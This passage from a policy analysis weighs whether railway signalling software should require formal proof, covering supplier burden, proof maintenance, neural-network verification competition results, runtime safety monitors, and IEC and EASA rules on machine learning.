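But a good operating record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 copies of an old interlocking have each run for 20 years without a dangerous failure. By the formula for failure-free testing, those 20,000 years of operation support a dangerous failure rate of at most about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 99% confidence, which meets SIL 3 but not SIL 4. The calculation also assumes that every copy ran the same version in similar conditions and that somebody would have noticed any dangerous failure.

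Engineers can sometimes carry out a proof after software is finished, as they did at Darlington and RATP. So the committee could let owners of existing software choose between a proof and a time-limited exemption. Software without available source code would need the exemption.

**A requirement would probably burden small suppliers more.** No past case settles this, but training, tool qualification and a first formal specification cost roughly the same whether a company sells one station or a hundred, so a small firm would pay more per station.

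A railway could ease the burden on bidders by supplying the proof tools, as RATP did when its insistence on B threatened to exclude bidders. It could also publish its safety rules in formal notation, so that bidders don't each have to formalise them. Proving may soon be the cheapest part of the work, now that AI agents can do much of it. A small company with a simple product could even gain, because its program is easier to prove than a large rival's. But the requirement would probably still favour bigger firms in its first years, when tools and trained people are scarce.

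Requiring proof could make updates slower or safer, and past cases support both predictions. Repairing proofs took a lot of work for seL4 and delayed releases at Amazon Web Services, while reusable proofs made later changes easier to check at Darlington and RATP.

The effect of a proof requirement on software updates seems to depend on whether the supplier designed the proof to be maintained as the software changes. A supplier who treated the proof as a one-time task would have a strong incentive to postpone updates, including security fixes. With automated proofs, a supplier could release a small correction with more confidence than it has today. The rule could encourage the second approach by requiring suppliers to deliver proofs that others can rerun.

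### What engineers can prove about neural networks

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on examples. No line of its code corresponds to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree. Structural coverage therefore gives an assessor almost no information, which makes proof more attractive for neural networks than for ordinary code.

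Proof tools for neural networks usually work with ranges. Suppose one unit computes max(0, *x* − *y*), where *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.2. Then *x* − *y* lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and so does the output. The tool passes this range to the next layer, and so on until it has a range for the final answer. If *y* lies between 0.3 and 0.5 instead, *x* − *y* may be negative or positive. The tool must then either approximate, which can make the final range too wide to be useful, or split the problem into two cases. With *n* such units there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

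An annual competition shows how far the tools have come. These are some of the networks in the 2026 round, as described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold for every state within fixed bounds |
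| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice over ranges of five inputs |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

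The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Engineers can thus prove useful facts about small networks and some facts about a network with 138 million parameters.

A network's size is a poor guide to how useful these results are, though. The properties checked on the smallest networks are the closest to real safety rules. For images, the usual property is local robustness, which means that every picture *x*′ whose pixel values differ from those of a particular picture *x* by at most *ε* gets the same label as *x*. Proving this for one picture does not prove it for the next. In one set of problems, the property covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a train shakes.

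Even local robustness often fails, at rates no railway would accept in a signalling function. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. If each pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range, a tool can certify the correct label for only 66.0% of the pictures. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the certified share is 35.5%.

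The vision transformers in the table are also much simpler than those in commercial use. They have only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The competition's language problems use a classifier of about 4,000 parameters. It receives sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of numbers, and the proof does not cover the language model.

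The tools also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Vibecheck, which a two-person team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, finished second with no such errors. Its result is encouraging for the supply of tools, but an assessor would want more than a good competition score. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for ordinary software.

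Many proof tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer on the train rounds each result, and another computer may round differently. Near the boundary between two answers, a network can therefore violate a property that has been proved. A proof requirement would have to specify which arithmetic the proof must cover.

Finally, a proof about a network alone may not carry over to the machine it controls, because the network's advice changes its sensor readings a second later. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for this harder problem, in which tools analyse the network and the vehicle or plant together.

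### Would the requirement exclude machine learning?

CENELEC's EN 50716 already rates artificial intelligence and machine learning "not recommended" for the software architecture at SIL 1 to 4, but a supplier can still use them if it records its reasons. A proof requirement would be stricter, because the supplier could not give written reasons in place of a missing proof.

The obstacle to proof is usually writing the specification. For example, a railway might want a camera system that detects a person on a level crossing. To prove that it does, an engineer would need a mathematical definition of "person" in terms of pixels. Nobody has one, which is largely why such a system would use a neural network.

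Where an exact specification exists, engineers can do much better. Aircraft collision-avoidance software can store its advice in a table. One version, already heavily reduced, takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained small networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified systems. They ran each network on every entry and put the ones it got wrong into a small correction table. The program checks the correction table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the combined system gets all of them right.

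This is an exhaustive test, not a proof about every possible flight, because real aircraft fly between the points in the table. An earlier version used provers to cover continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Both versions depend on a correct table.

For most other uses, a requirement would push the proof onto a simpler program around the network. Suppose a network on a driverless train proposes a speed, and a small conventional program calculates the highest safe speed from the signals and the track. The train then uses:

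speed = min(network's proposal, safe speed)

The smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them, so the train cannot exceed the safe speed whatever the network proposes. Only the conventional program needs a proof, so the engineer never has to look inside the network. CENELEC rates a related technique as recommended at every SIL: the "safety bag", an independent monitor that keeps the main program from doing something dangerous.

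A monitor of this kind works only if it can detect danger without the network. It can stop a train from speeding, but not from hitting a person whom only the network could detect from camera images. A strict proof requirement would effectively ban the use of networks for functions like detecting people.

The IEC is moving towards a more flexible scheme. The draft scope of the third edition of IEC 61508 divides such software into three technology classes. Roughly, engineers can develop class I software under existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and for class III nobody has identified adequate methods. The standard would apply to class I, and to class II together with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not to class III.

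That specification is still in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the listing for its third part, shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project listing for the first part, it will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. The last category would presumably include a model that writes proofs. A preparatory technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), described conventional safety functions as a way to guard AI-controlled equipment.

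In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits how critical machine learning software may be. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept no machine learning in items at levels A and B, the two most demanding. EASA also does not relax its requirements because a network is only one part of a larger system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, the agency says that certified systems may not keep learning in operation and that changes to a model must go through a controlled process.

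These limits come from EASA's guidance and from new rules it proposed in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the new framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The third issue of the guidance, which adds further techniques and more autonomous systems, was still a proposal when EASA (2026) described it in a paper for a conference in September 2026.

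EASA does not require proof for neural networks, but it is exploring formal methods as one way to meet its objectives. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. Engineers could use them to assess whether small changes in the input disrupted the estimate and whether the network behaved as intended. The estimates go to maintenance staff on the ground, so a mistake would seldom endanger a flight directly.

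The American regulator has started with an equally modest case, a level D Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown how to fit machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C. So nobody has yet certified a neural network at the levels where a proof requirement would matter most, and banning neural networks at those levels would change little in aviation for now.

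The strongest argument against a ban is that human drivers may be less safe than the networks it would exclude. Drivers get tired, and nobody has proved that they will see a person on the track. If a network detected people more reliably than drivers do, keeping it off trains could lead to more deaths. A committee could allow an exception for tasks that people do today, and ask the supplier to show by trials that the network does them better. Such a trial would not take the 52,500 years needed to support a SIL 4 claim, because drivers make mistakes far more often than SIL 4 allows. But it would show only that the network performs better than a driver, so the supplier could not claim SIL 4.
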